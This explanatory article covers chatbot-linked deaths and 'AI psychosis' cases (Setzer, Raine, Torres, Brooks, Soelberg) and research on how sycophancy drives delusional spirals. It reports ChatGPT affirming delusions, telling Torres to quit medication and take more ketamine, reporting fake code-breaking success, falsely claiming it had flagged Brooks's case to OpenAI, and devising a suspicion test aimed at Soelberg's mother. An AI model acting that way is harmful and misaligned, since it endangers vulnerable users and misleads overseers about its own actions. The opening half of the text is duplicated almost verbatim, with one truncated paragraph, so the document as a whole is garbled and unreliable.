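# Chatbot-linked deaths and "AI psychosis" cases beyond Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

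## The two teenage cases and what a pattern would mean

A chatbot-linked death is one in which relatives, reporters, officials or lawyers say that conversations with a chatbot played a part. The term does not imply that the chatbot caused the death. A chatbot here is a program such as ChatGPT that converses with its user and runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of it. Reports of such deaths go back to 2023. They partly overlap with reports of "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions or other psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Some of the people who died had no reported delusions, and most people in the reports of AI psychosis survived.

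Two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, made the subject widely known. Parents of both testified before Congress in September 2025.

### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, said he had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk with fictional characters. Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had weighed whether the conversations contributed to the death. They disclosed no terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal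 or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and within a few months was confiding suicidal thoughts to it. His parents sued its maker, OpenAI, in August 2025. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against the company. They allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family, discouraged him from confiding in them and gave him information about suicide. He was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and which most later ChatGPT lawsuits also name. Plaintiffs were still filing complaints against the company, on various grounds, in October 2026, when *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling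 Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) discussed thirteen of them.

In its November 2025 court response to the Raines, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) also reports the company's argument that Adam's suicidal thoughts began, by his own account in the chats, several years before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI called his use "misuse" because its terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and said he had disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. It accused the parents of quoting the chats selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, disputes the company's account.

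Both sides could be right about the logs. A chatbot can point someone to a crisis line a hundred times and still produce harmful replies during the same months, and OpenAI has said that its safeguards can weaken over long exchanges. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but a bad reply is also most dangerous to a user who already has such thoughts. While the transcripts stay sealed, outsiders can't check either side's account of them.

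In March 2023, eleven months before Setzer's death, a Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with "Eliza", a chatbot on an app called Chai. His widow, who shared the chat logs with journalists, said he had become extremely anxious about climate change. The chatbot reportedly encouraged his belief that AI would save the planet if he sacrificed his life. Chai's founder acknowledged the incident and said the company was working on the model's safety. The case involved both a suicide and something close to a delusion, which is absent from the public accounts of the two teenagers.

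### Delusion, psychosis and a disputed name

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly against strong contrary evidence. Psychiatry's two main diagnostic manuals share the core of this definition, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares their wording. The American DSM-5-TR requires a fixed belief that does not yield to conflicting evidence, and the World Health Organization's ICD-11 adds that the belief must not be normal in the person's culture. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality whose symptoms include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking. AI psychosis is not a recognised diagnosis.

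Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, raised the idea behind "AI psychosis" in August 2023 in an editorial for the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, where he asked whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, he argued that talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine creates a mental conflict that might set off psychosis in someone predisposed, especially if the machine keeps confirming far-fetched ideas. Østergaard had no verified cases then and made up his examples, including a user who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot. The label spread with press coverage in 2025. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard says he is "quite certain" that the relationship is causal, but calls his opinion uninteresting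 until someone tests it.

Some researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions" because "AI psychosis" suggests that AI has been shown to be the cause, and implies a wider range of symptoms than the reports describe. Au Yeung and colleagues note that the reported cases consist mostly of delusions, with few hallucinations and little of the disordered speech that clinicians see in schizophrenia. They add that people already stretch "AI psychosis" to cover mania without psychotic symptoms, and emotional dependence that looks more like an addiction.

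*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) defines the replacement term, "AI-associated delusions", as persistent false beliefs that sustained interaction with AI has actively "co-constructed". This definition is not entirely neutral, because it already gives the chatbot a share in making the belief. The reason for the wording is that a chatbot can reply to the user and add details to the delusion, which radio, television and satellites could not do, although people have had delusions about them for as long as they have existed.

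### How a delusional spiral may work

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot build on each other's statements until the user firmly believes something false. The usual explanation starts with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

Sycophancy comes largely from training. Once a language model can produce fluent text, developers commonly have people rate its answers and then adjust the model towards the answers that score well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The ratings are meant to capture helpfulness, but *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how raters, like everyone else, prefer to hear that they are right, so a model optimised for their approval learns to agree. Commercial incentives can also encourage sycophancy, because users may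 spend more time with a chatbot that validates them. OpenAI withdrew one update to GPT-4o in 2025 after finding it too sycophantic.

The user contributes by treating the chatbot's agreement as evidence. This is reasonable with people, since a friend who agrees with a strange idea has usually thought about it and might have objected. Agreement from a sycophantic chatbot is much weaker evidence, because the chatbot would probably have agreed with a different idea too. But its replies are confident and well written, and Dohnány and colleagues cite evidence that users underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are.

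The user then writes again, believing the idea somewhat more strongly and stating it more boldly. A chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so the next reply draws on the bolder claim and agrees with that too. With nobody else in the conversation to object, a suspicion about one colleague can grow in small steps into a plot involving the whole office.

Dohnány and colleagues compare the result to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for two people who share and reinforce one delusion. Augustin and colleagues accept this only as a metaphor, since a chatbot has no beliefs to share. They also doubt that sycophancy alone explains the result. Chatbots mirror a user's vocabulary and sentence structure, and they keep producing new material fitted to the user's history, which can add much more to a delusion than agreement would.

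Dohnány and colleagues looked for this feedback loop in 300 simulated ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. But no human took part, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot copies to adopt set personas, some of them meant to reinforce paranoia, so the experiment is better evidence about how the software adapts than about what happens to a person.

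### A rational user can spiral too

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether only gullible or already ill users can be drawn in this way. The model's user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she revises her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require, given what she assumes about her source. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model they are safe, but she starts by giving each possibility a 50% probability.

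Every round of conversation goes as follows:

1. She voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so six times in ten.
2. The chatbot privately receives two new pieces of evidence, each with a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth.
3. It reports one piece. An impartial reply gives one of the two at random, honestly. A sycophantic reply gives whatever most strengthens the opinion she has just voiced, false or not.
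4. She updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

With these settings, each report of danger multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5). One report raises her confidence in it from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. Once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by twelve, her confidence is above 99%. The feedback arises in the first step, because the surer she becomes, the more often she voices the false opinion and the more often a sycophantic chatbot supports it, even though the chatbot isn't trying to persuade her of anything.

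Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every setting. They counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. A sycophancy rate of 10% raised the frequency significantly. At 100%, half of the conversations ended in the false belief, because the replies carried no information and the user's first remark decided the direction. For comparison, they ran a chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled the user less often than the sycophantic chatbot at every setting above zero, which is the reason to blame sycophancy in particular and not only made-up evidence.

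Restricting the chatbot to true statements lowered the rate of spirals, but it could still mislead by choosing which truths to report. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic lowered the rate much further. Even with the warning, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the user noticed the flattery and discounted it. In two well-known real cases, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks also came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

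The warned user is the more interesting result, to my mind the only surprising one, but her risk has to be small.

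## The two teenage cases and what a pattern would mean

A chatbot-linked death is one in which relatives, reporters, officials or lawyers say that conversations with a chatbot played a part. The label does not assert that the chatbot caused the death. A chatbot here is a program such as ChatGPT that converses with users through a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of it. Reports of such deaths go back to 2023. They partly overlap with reports of "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions or other psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Some of the people who died had no reported delusions, and most people in the AI psychosis reports survived.

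Two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, made the subject widely known. Parents of both testified before Congress in September 2025.

### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk with fictional characters. Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had considered whether the conversations contributed to the death. They disclosed no terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise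 the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. According to his parents, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. They sued its maker, OpenAI, in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against the company. His parents allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family, discouraged him from confiding in them and gave him information about suicide. He was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and which most of the later ChatGPT lawsuits also name. Complaints against the company, on various grounds, were still arriving in October 2026, when *Another Week of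 Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covered thirteen of them.

OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and saying that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) also reports the company's argument that, by his own account in the chats, Adam had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI called his use "misuse" because its terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and said that he had disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. It accused the parents of quoting selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, disputes the company's account.

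Both sides could be right about the logs. A chatbot can point someone to a crisis line a hundred times and still give harmful replies elsewhere in the same months of conversation, and OpenAI has said that its safeguards can weaken over long exchanges. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but a bad reply is also most dangerous to someone who already has such thoughts. Outsiders can't check either side's account of the transcripts while they remain sealed.

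In March 2023, eleven months before Setzer's death, a Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with "Eliza", a chatbot on an app called Chai. His widow, who shared the chat logs with journalists, said he had become extremely anxious about climate change. The chatbot reportedly encouraged his belief that AI would save the planet if he sacrificed his life. Chai's founder acknowledged the incident and said the company was working on the model's safety. The case combines a suicide with something close to a delusion, which the public accounts of the two teenagers do not describe.

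### Delusion, psychosis and a disputed name

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly against strong contrary evidence. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in psychiatry's two main diagnostic manuals, which agree on this core meaning. The American DSM-5-TR requires a fixed belief that does not change when the person meets conflicting evidence, and the World Health Organization's ICD-11 adds that the belief must not be normal in the person's culture. Psychosis is a broader condition, a loss of contact with reality whose symptoms include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking. "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis.

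Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, raised the idea behind the term "AI psychosis" in an August 2023 editorial for the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, which asked whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, he argued that talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine produces a mental conflict that might set off psychosis in someone predisposed, especially if the machine keeps confirming far-fetched ideas. Østergaard had no verified cases then and made up his examples, including a user who thinks that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot. The term spread with press coverage in 2025. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard says he is "quite certain" that the relationship is causal, but that his opinion is not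 interesting until someone tests it.

Some researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions" to "AI psychosis", partly because the latter suggests that AI has been shown to cause the psychosis. The word "psychosis" also implies symptoms that are rare in the reports. Au Yeung and colleagues note that the reported cases consist mostly of delusions, with few hallucinations and little of the disordered speech of classical psychosis. They add that people already stretch the term "AI psychosis" to cover mania without psychotic symptoms, and emotional dependence that looks more like an addiction.

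*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) defines AI-associated delusions as persistent false beliefs that user and chatbot have "co-constructed" through sustained interaction. Defined this way, the replacement term is less neutral than it looks, because it already gives the chatbot a share in making the belief. The paper uses this definition because, although people have long had delusions about radio, television and satellites, a television set did not answer the viewer and add details to the delusion.

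### How a delusional spiral may work

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot build on each other's statements until the user firmly believes something false. The usual explanation starts with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate.

Sycophancy seems to come largely from training. After a language model has learned to produce fluent text, developers commonly have people rate its answers and then adjust the model towards the answers that score well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), developers use approval as a stand-in for helpfulness, but raters prefer to hear that they are right, so the model learns to agree. Commercial incentives can also encourage sycophancy, because users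 may spend more time with a chatbot that validates them. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after finding it too sycophantic.

The user then takes the chatbot's agreement as evidence. This is reasonable with people, since a friend who agrees with a strange idea has usually thought about it and might have objected. A sycophantic chatbot's agreement is much weaker evidence, because the chatbot would probably have agreed with a different idea too. But its reply is confident and well written, and Dohnány and colleagues cite evidence that users underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are.

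The user then writes again, believing the idea somewhat more strongly and stating it more boldly. A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, so its next answer draws on the bolder claim and agrees with that too. With nobody else in the conversation to object, a suspicion about one colleague can grow in small steps into a belief that the whole office is plotting.

Dohnány and colleagues compare the result to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for two people who share and reinforce one delusion. Augustin and colleagues accept this only as a metaphor, since a chatbot has no beliefs to share. They also doubt that sycophancy fully explains the effect. Chatbots mirror a user's vocabulary and sentence structure and produce endless new material fitted to the user's history, which can enrich a delusion far more than agreement alone would.

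To test whether a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other's paranoia, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. However, no human took part, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot copies to adopt set personas, some of them meant to reinforce paranoia. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how the software adapts than about what happens to a person.

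### A rational user can spiral too

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether a spiral needs a gullible or already ill user. The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she revises her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require, given what she assumes about her source. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and she starts out giving each possibility a 50% chance. In the model, vaccines are safe.

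Every round of conversation goes as follows:

1. She voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so six times in ten.
2. The chatbot privately receives two new pieces of evidence, each with a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth.
3. It reports one piece. An impartial reply gives one of the two at random, honestly. A sycophantic reply gives whatever most strengthens the opinion she has just voiced, false or not.
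4. She updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

With these settings, each report of danger multiplies her odds of believing the falsehood by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5). The first report raises her confidence in it from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. Once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by twelve, her confidence is above 99%. The first step creates the feedback, because the surer she becomes, the more often she voices the false opinion and the more often a sycophantic chatbot supports it. This happens even though the chatbot isn't trying to persuade her of anything.

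Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every setting. They counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. A sycophancy rate of 10% was enough to raise the frequency significantly. At 100%, half of the conversations ended in the false belief, because the replies carried no information and the direction depended on the user's first remark. They also tested a chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled the user less often than the sycophantic one at every setting above zero, so made-up evidence alone does not explain the effect.

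Two remedies made spirals less common but didn't eliminate them. Restricting the chatbot to true statements lowered the rate, but it could still mislead by choosing which truths to report. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also lowered the rate, but spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the simulated user noticed the flattery and discounted it. Even with both remedies, the risk stayed above the baseline once a fifth of replies were sycophantic, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect than fabrication. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two real users whose spirals newspapers documented, also kept spiralling after they came to suspect sycophancy.

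The warned user's risk is necessarily small in absolute terms. If she starts at even odds and has an accurate picture of her source, she will become 99% sure of the wrong answer at most about one time in a hundred, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy she thinks possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. That is true of real rates, but a simulated rate can't be used as one. The researchers chose the settings arbitrarily, within what seemed plausible, and their simulated user has no friends, doctor or newspaper to consult.

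Even the amount of sycophancy to assume in the simulation is uncertain. Chandra and colleagues cite a range of 50 to 70% from a test of leading models called SycEval. Au Yeung and colleagues cite about 15% from the same test, which is the rate at which models abandoned a correct answer to suit a user's mistaken belief. That rate is more relevant to delusions. The simulation shows that even a fully rational user can spiral, but estimating how often this happens requires other kinds of evidence.

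### Three things "pattern" can mean

People who say that the cases form a pattern may mean only that they resemble one another. Au Yeung and colleagues list recurring themes in the reports of delusions, including a spiritual awakening, a conscious or even godlike chatbot, and a romance that the chatbot returns. They also describe a typical course in which everyday use gradually drifts into unusual beliefs. Setzer's and Raine's families both claim that a chatbot displaced the people around their son, although Setzer used a product for role-play with characters and Raine used a general assistant. Resemblance is the easiest kind of pattern to support, but also the easiest to produce by accident, because journalists are more likely to hear about dramatic cases, and a reporter who has written about one case is likely to recognise the next by its likeness to the first.

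It is harder to support the claim that more suicides or psychotic episodes occur among chatbot users than chance would produce. Judging that claim requires the base rate, meaning how often such events happen in a population anyway. ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions of users. Some of them would die by suicide or have a first psychotic episode in any given year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of those would have used one shortly before, simply because so many people do. Collecting more cases, however similar, doesn't show whether the rate is higher than expected. A comparison with similar people who don't use chatbots would help, as would a count of heavy users who came to no harm. Both Au Yeung and colleagues and Augustin and colleagues point out that this count is missing.

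The claim that matters most in court is that a common product design, especially sycophancy, causes the harm. Similarities between cases don't establish this, since delusions about radio or satellites can resemble one another without anyone concluding that the technology caused them. The overall death rate doesn't settle the question either. Dohnány and colleagues note that some users report that chatbots reduced their suicidal thoughts, so a design could contribute to some deaths and prevent others while the overall rate hardly changed. "Cause" can also mean that a chatbot worsens an existing illness or that it starts one in somebody who was well.

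The spiral mechanism is an account of how people come to believe false things, so it fits the Belgian man better than it fits Adam Raine, whose parents do not allege a delusion. Chandra and colleagues mention a possibly related process, co-rumination, in which adolescent friends keep validating each other's negative thoughts and both grow more anxious and depressed. But their model does not simulate co-rumination, so even firm proof that sycophancy produces delusions would not establish what caused Raine's death.

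## What newspaper investigations and conversation records show

### Eugene Torres and the simulated world

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, gave New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill more than 2,000 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, all from a single week. Hill told his story in *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (June 2025). Torres had used ChatGPT since 2024 for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025, just after a difficult breakup, he started discussing simulation theory with it, the idea that the world is a digital copy run by a powerful computer. He and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality.

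Torres told ChatGPT, in response to its question, that reality had never really seemed to glitch, but that he did sense a wrongness about the world. ChatGPT's replies grew longer and more rapturous, and soon described him as one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake them from within. He came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it.

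Torres told ChatGPT which drugs he took and asked how to get out. It told him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, to take more of the dissociative anaesthetic ketamine, and to have "minimal interaction" with people. He obeyed and cut ties with friends and family, though he kept going to work. He said he chatted for up to 16 hours a day. About five days in, he wrote that a message had told him to get mental help and then vanished. ChatGPT attributed the message to "the Pattern", part of the story he and ChatGPT had built up.

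Torres began to doubt ChatGPT when its suggestions for raising $20 to renew his subscription failed. He demanded the truth, and it replied that it had manipulated him and 12 other people. It then urged him to alert OpenAI and the press. Jared Moore, a Stanford computer scientist, read this confession as more sycophancy, with ChatGPT now agreeing with Torres's suspicion that it had deceived him. When Hill's article appeared, Torres was still talking to ChatGPT. He believed that it was sentient and that he had to stop OpenAI from removing its morality.

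Gruber (2025), a technology blogger, objected that Hill's evidence shows ChatGPT feeding Torres's delusions but not causing them. Torres brought up the simulation himself, and to Gruber, a man on sleeping pills, anti-anxiety medication and ketamine doesn't sound as if he had been stable before. Gruber is right that the article can't establish cause, and ketamine can distort perception on its own. But Gruber's claim that Torres was already unwell and deluded needs evidence too. Curiosity about simulation theory isn't a delusion, and in the published exchange ChatGPT introduced the ideas of glitches and the Breakers.

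Another man in Hill's article, 35-year-old Alexander Taylor, had already been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. He had used ChatGPT for years without trouble. In March 2025 he began writing a novel with it, and they started discussing whether AI could be sentient. He fell in love with an AI entity he called Juliet, then became convinced that OpenAI had killed her. ChatGPT offered him crisis counselling resources shortly before police shot him dead in a confrontation that April. The years of harmless use suggest that something changed in the spring, but both of his illnesses can worsen without an outside trigger.

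According to The New York Times, such reports began before OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April 2025 and continued after the company withdrew it, so the update can't explain all of them. Vie McCoy, the technology chief of an AI research firm, sent 38 AI models prompts that suggested possible psychosis, such as claims to be divine or to speak with spirits, and found a broader tendency to affirm them. GPT-4o did so 68% of the time.

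### Allan Brooks and the million words

In August 2025, Hill and her colleague Dylan Freedman published a much closer reading of a single delusional spiral, which DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, sent them his entire ChatGPT history. The spiral lasted 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025, or about 14 hours a day. Brooks wrote some 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote over a million. Hill and Freedman read hundreds of pages themselves, used AI systems to search and summarise the rest, and wrote code to check the statistics.

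Brooks's eight-year-old son wanted him to watch a video about pi, which led Brooks to ask ChatGPT to explain the number. The conversation moved on to number theory and physics. When Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, ChatGPT called the observation "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, identified this as the point where ChatGPT's answers, until then fairly straightforward and accurate, became flattering.

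ChatGPT soon described Brooks's vague idea about time and mathematics as "revolutionary". Brooks, who had not finished high school, was sceptical. Around midnight, eight hours after the first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

Brooks wanted proof, and ChatGPT, which he had by now named Lawrence, offered to test the theory by breaking the encryption that protects payments and private messages. It wrote real programs for this, and when they made little progress, it reported success anyway. Brooks now had what looked like experimental results, which are harder to dismiss than compliments, and he didn't have the training to see that they were fake. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Hill and Freedman asked to look at the work, found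 that the work confused the precise technical meanings of words with looser ones.

A failure of the encryption would have put the world in danger, so Brooks, at ChatGPT's urging, contacted the US National Security Agency, Canada's cybersecurity centre and numerous security professionals. The only reply came from a mathematician at an American federal agency, who asked for proof. The lack of other replies would ordinarily suggest that Brooks was wrong, but ChatGPT told him it showed how serious his findings were. It added that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

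Brooks stayed in contact with friends during this period, unlike the isolated person in the usual account of a spiral. He sent screenshots to Louis, his best friend of 20 years, who told him he might be onto something and was drawn into the delusion along with other friends. None of them could judge the mathematics either, and ChatGPT was drafting business plans that included jobs for them.

Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, over twice a day on average, and each time it told him the work was real. He then described the discovery to Google's chatbot Gemini, which he used at his job. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks confronted ChatGPT, which conceded after a long exchange that the discovery was not real.

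Hill and Freedman tested whether Gemini was safer than ChatGPT by giving excerpts from the conversation, each under 20 messages long, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both models continued the conversation much as ChatGPT had, wherever they entered it. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. Gemini had been able to contradict him before because he gave it the whole story in his first message, with no earlier agreement to build on. The test covered only single replies to short excerpts, but it suggests that the accumulated conversation mattered more than which chatbot he used. Opening a new chat in ChatGPT might not have helped, because a memory feature OpenAI introduced in February carried details over from old chats.

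Professionals disagreed about whether Brooks had been psychotic. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She thought his cannabis use was significant because cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without psychological problems, though he had increased his intake during the three weeks. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional. Some of the difference may be because Vasan read the chats, while the therapist saw Brooks in person two months later.

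### Reports that ChatGPT never made

Brooks tried to report to OpenAI what had happened, and asked ChatGPT to help. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes what Steven Adler found when he studied the full chats. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, partly on safety. ChatGPT told Brooks that it was escalating the conversation for review, that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the case was now marked as a high-severity incident. According to Futurism, when Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT said the conversation had automatically set off an internal process.

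None of this was true. ChatGPT had no means of reporting a conversation to OpenAI. It was so insistent that Adler, who knew how the systems worked, wondered whether it had gained the ability since he left the company. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not. Transcripts are good evidence of what a chatbot told its user, but its statements about its own actions and motives need checking against other sources, including its claim in Torres's chat that there were 12 other victims.

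Adler also found that OpenAI already had software that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but had not connected it to anything that would intervene. When Brooks wrote directly to the company's support staff, he mostly got generic answers, including advice on personalisation settings. In one reply, which Hill and Freedman thought a human had written, support staff acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved responses to people in distress. Brooks later sued the company.

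### Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams

On 5 August 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found that Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, had killed his mother, Suzanne Eberson Adams, 83, and himself in the house they shared. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025) described the killing of Adams as apparently the first documented murder by a troubled person who had been talking extensively with a chatbot.

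Soelberg had problems long before ChatGPT existed. A former technology manager, he moved in with his mother in 2018 after a divorce. Police reports from late 2018 onwards describe alcoholism, suicide threats and attempts, and complaints that he had threatened others. His mother told friends that she wanted him to move out.

In the spring of 2025, Soelberg began telling ChatGPT about a surveillance campaign against him, and its replies almost always agreed with him. He called the chatbot Bobby, and its saved memory described Bobby as an approachable man in an untucked baseball shirt. When Soelberg wrote that his mother and a friend of hers had tried to poison him through the air vents of his car, ChatGPT replied that it believed him and that his mother's involvement made the betrayal worse. He also uploaded a receipt for Chinese food and asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in it. The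 reply listed supposed references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.

Like Brooks, Soelberg also asked ChatGPT for an outside opinion on his sanity. It produced a "clinical cognitive profile" that put his delusion risk "near zero". OpenAI said the chatbot had encouraged Soelberg to contact outside professionals. In the chats The Wall Street Journal reviewed, it suggested that he contact emergency services about the supposed poisoning. That advice might have put him in touch with someone who could help, but it also treated the poisoning as a real emergency.

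After Soelberg became suspicious of a shared printer that blinked when he passed, ChatGPT told him to disconnect it, move it and note how his mother reacted. If she got angry immediately, he was to document the time, her words and their intensity. ChatGPT went beyond agreeing with him by giving him a test that would treat an argument over the printer as evidence against her and let him generate new suspicions at home.

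All of this comes from material that Soelberg chose to post. The Journal worked from nearly 23 hours of videos he had put on Instagram and YouTube, most of which showed him scrolling through his chats. It did not have the full log. He presumably posted conversations he found impressive or that supported his fears, and if ChatGPT contradicted him at other times, he had little reason to film it. The videos no longer appeared to be online by the time Gizmodo published *Connecticut Man’s Case Believed to Be First Murder-Suicide Associated With AI Psychosis*, so other people can't easily check the Journal's reading of them.

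Both estates have sued OpenAI. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, filed in San Francisco Superior Court in December 2025, and Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, filed in federal court on 29 December. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes the bank's allegation that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of Soelberg's delusional thinking and built it into a universe that became his whole life. Lyons alleges that neither death would have occurred without Soelberg's "relationship" with the chatbot.

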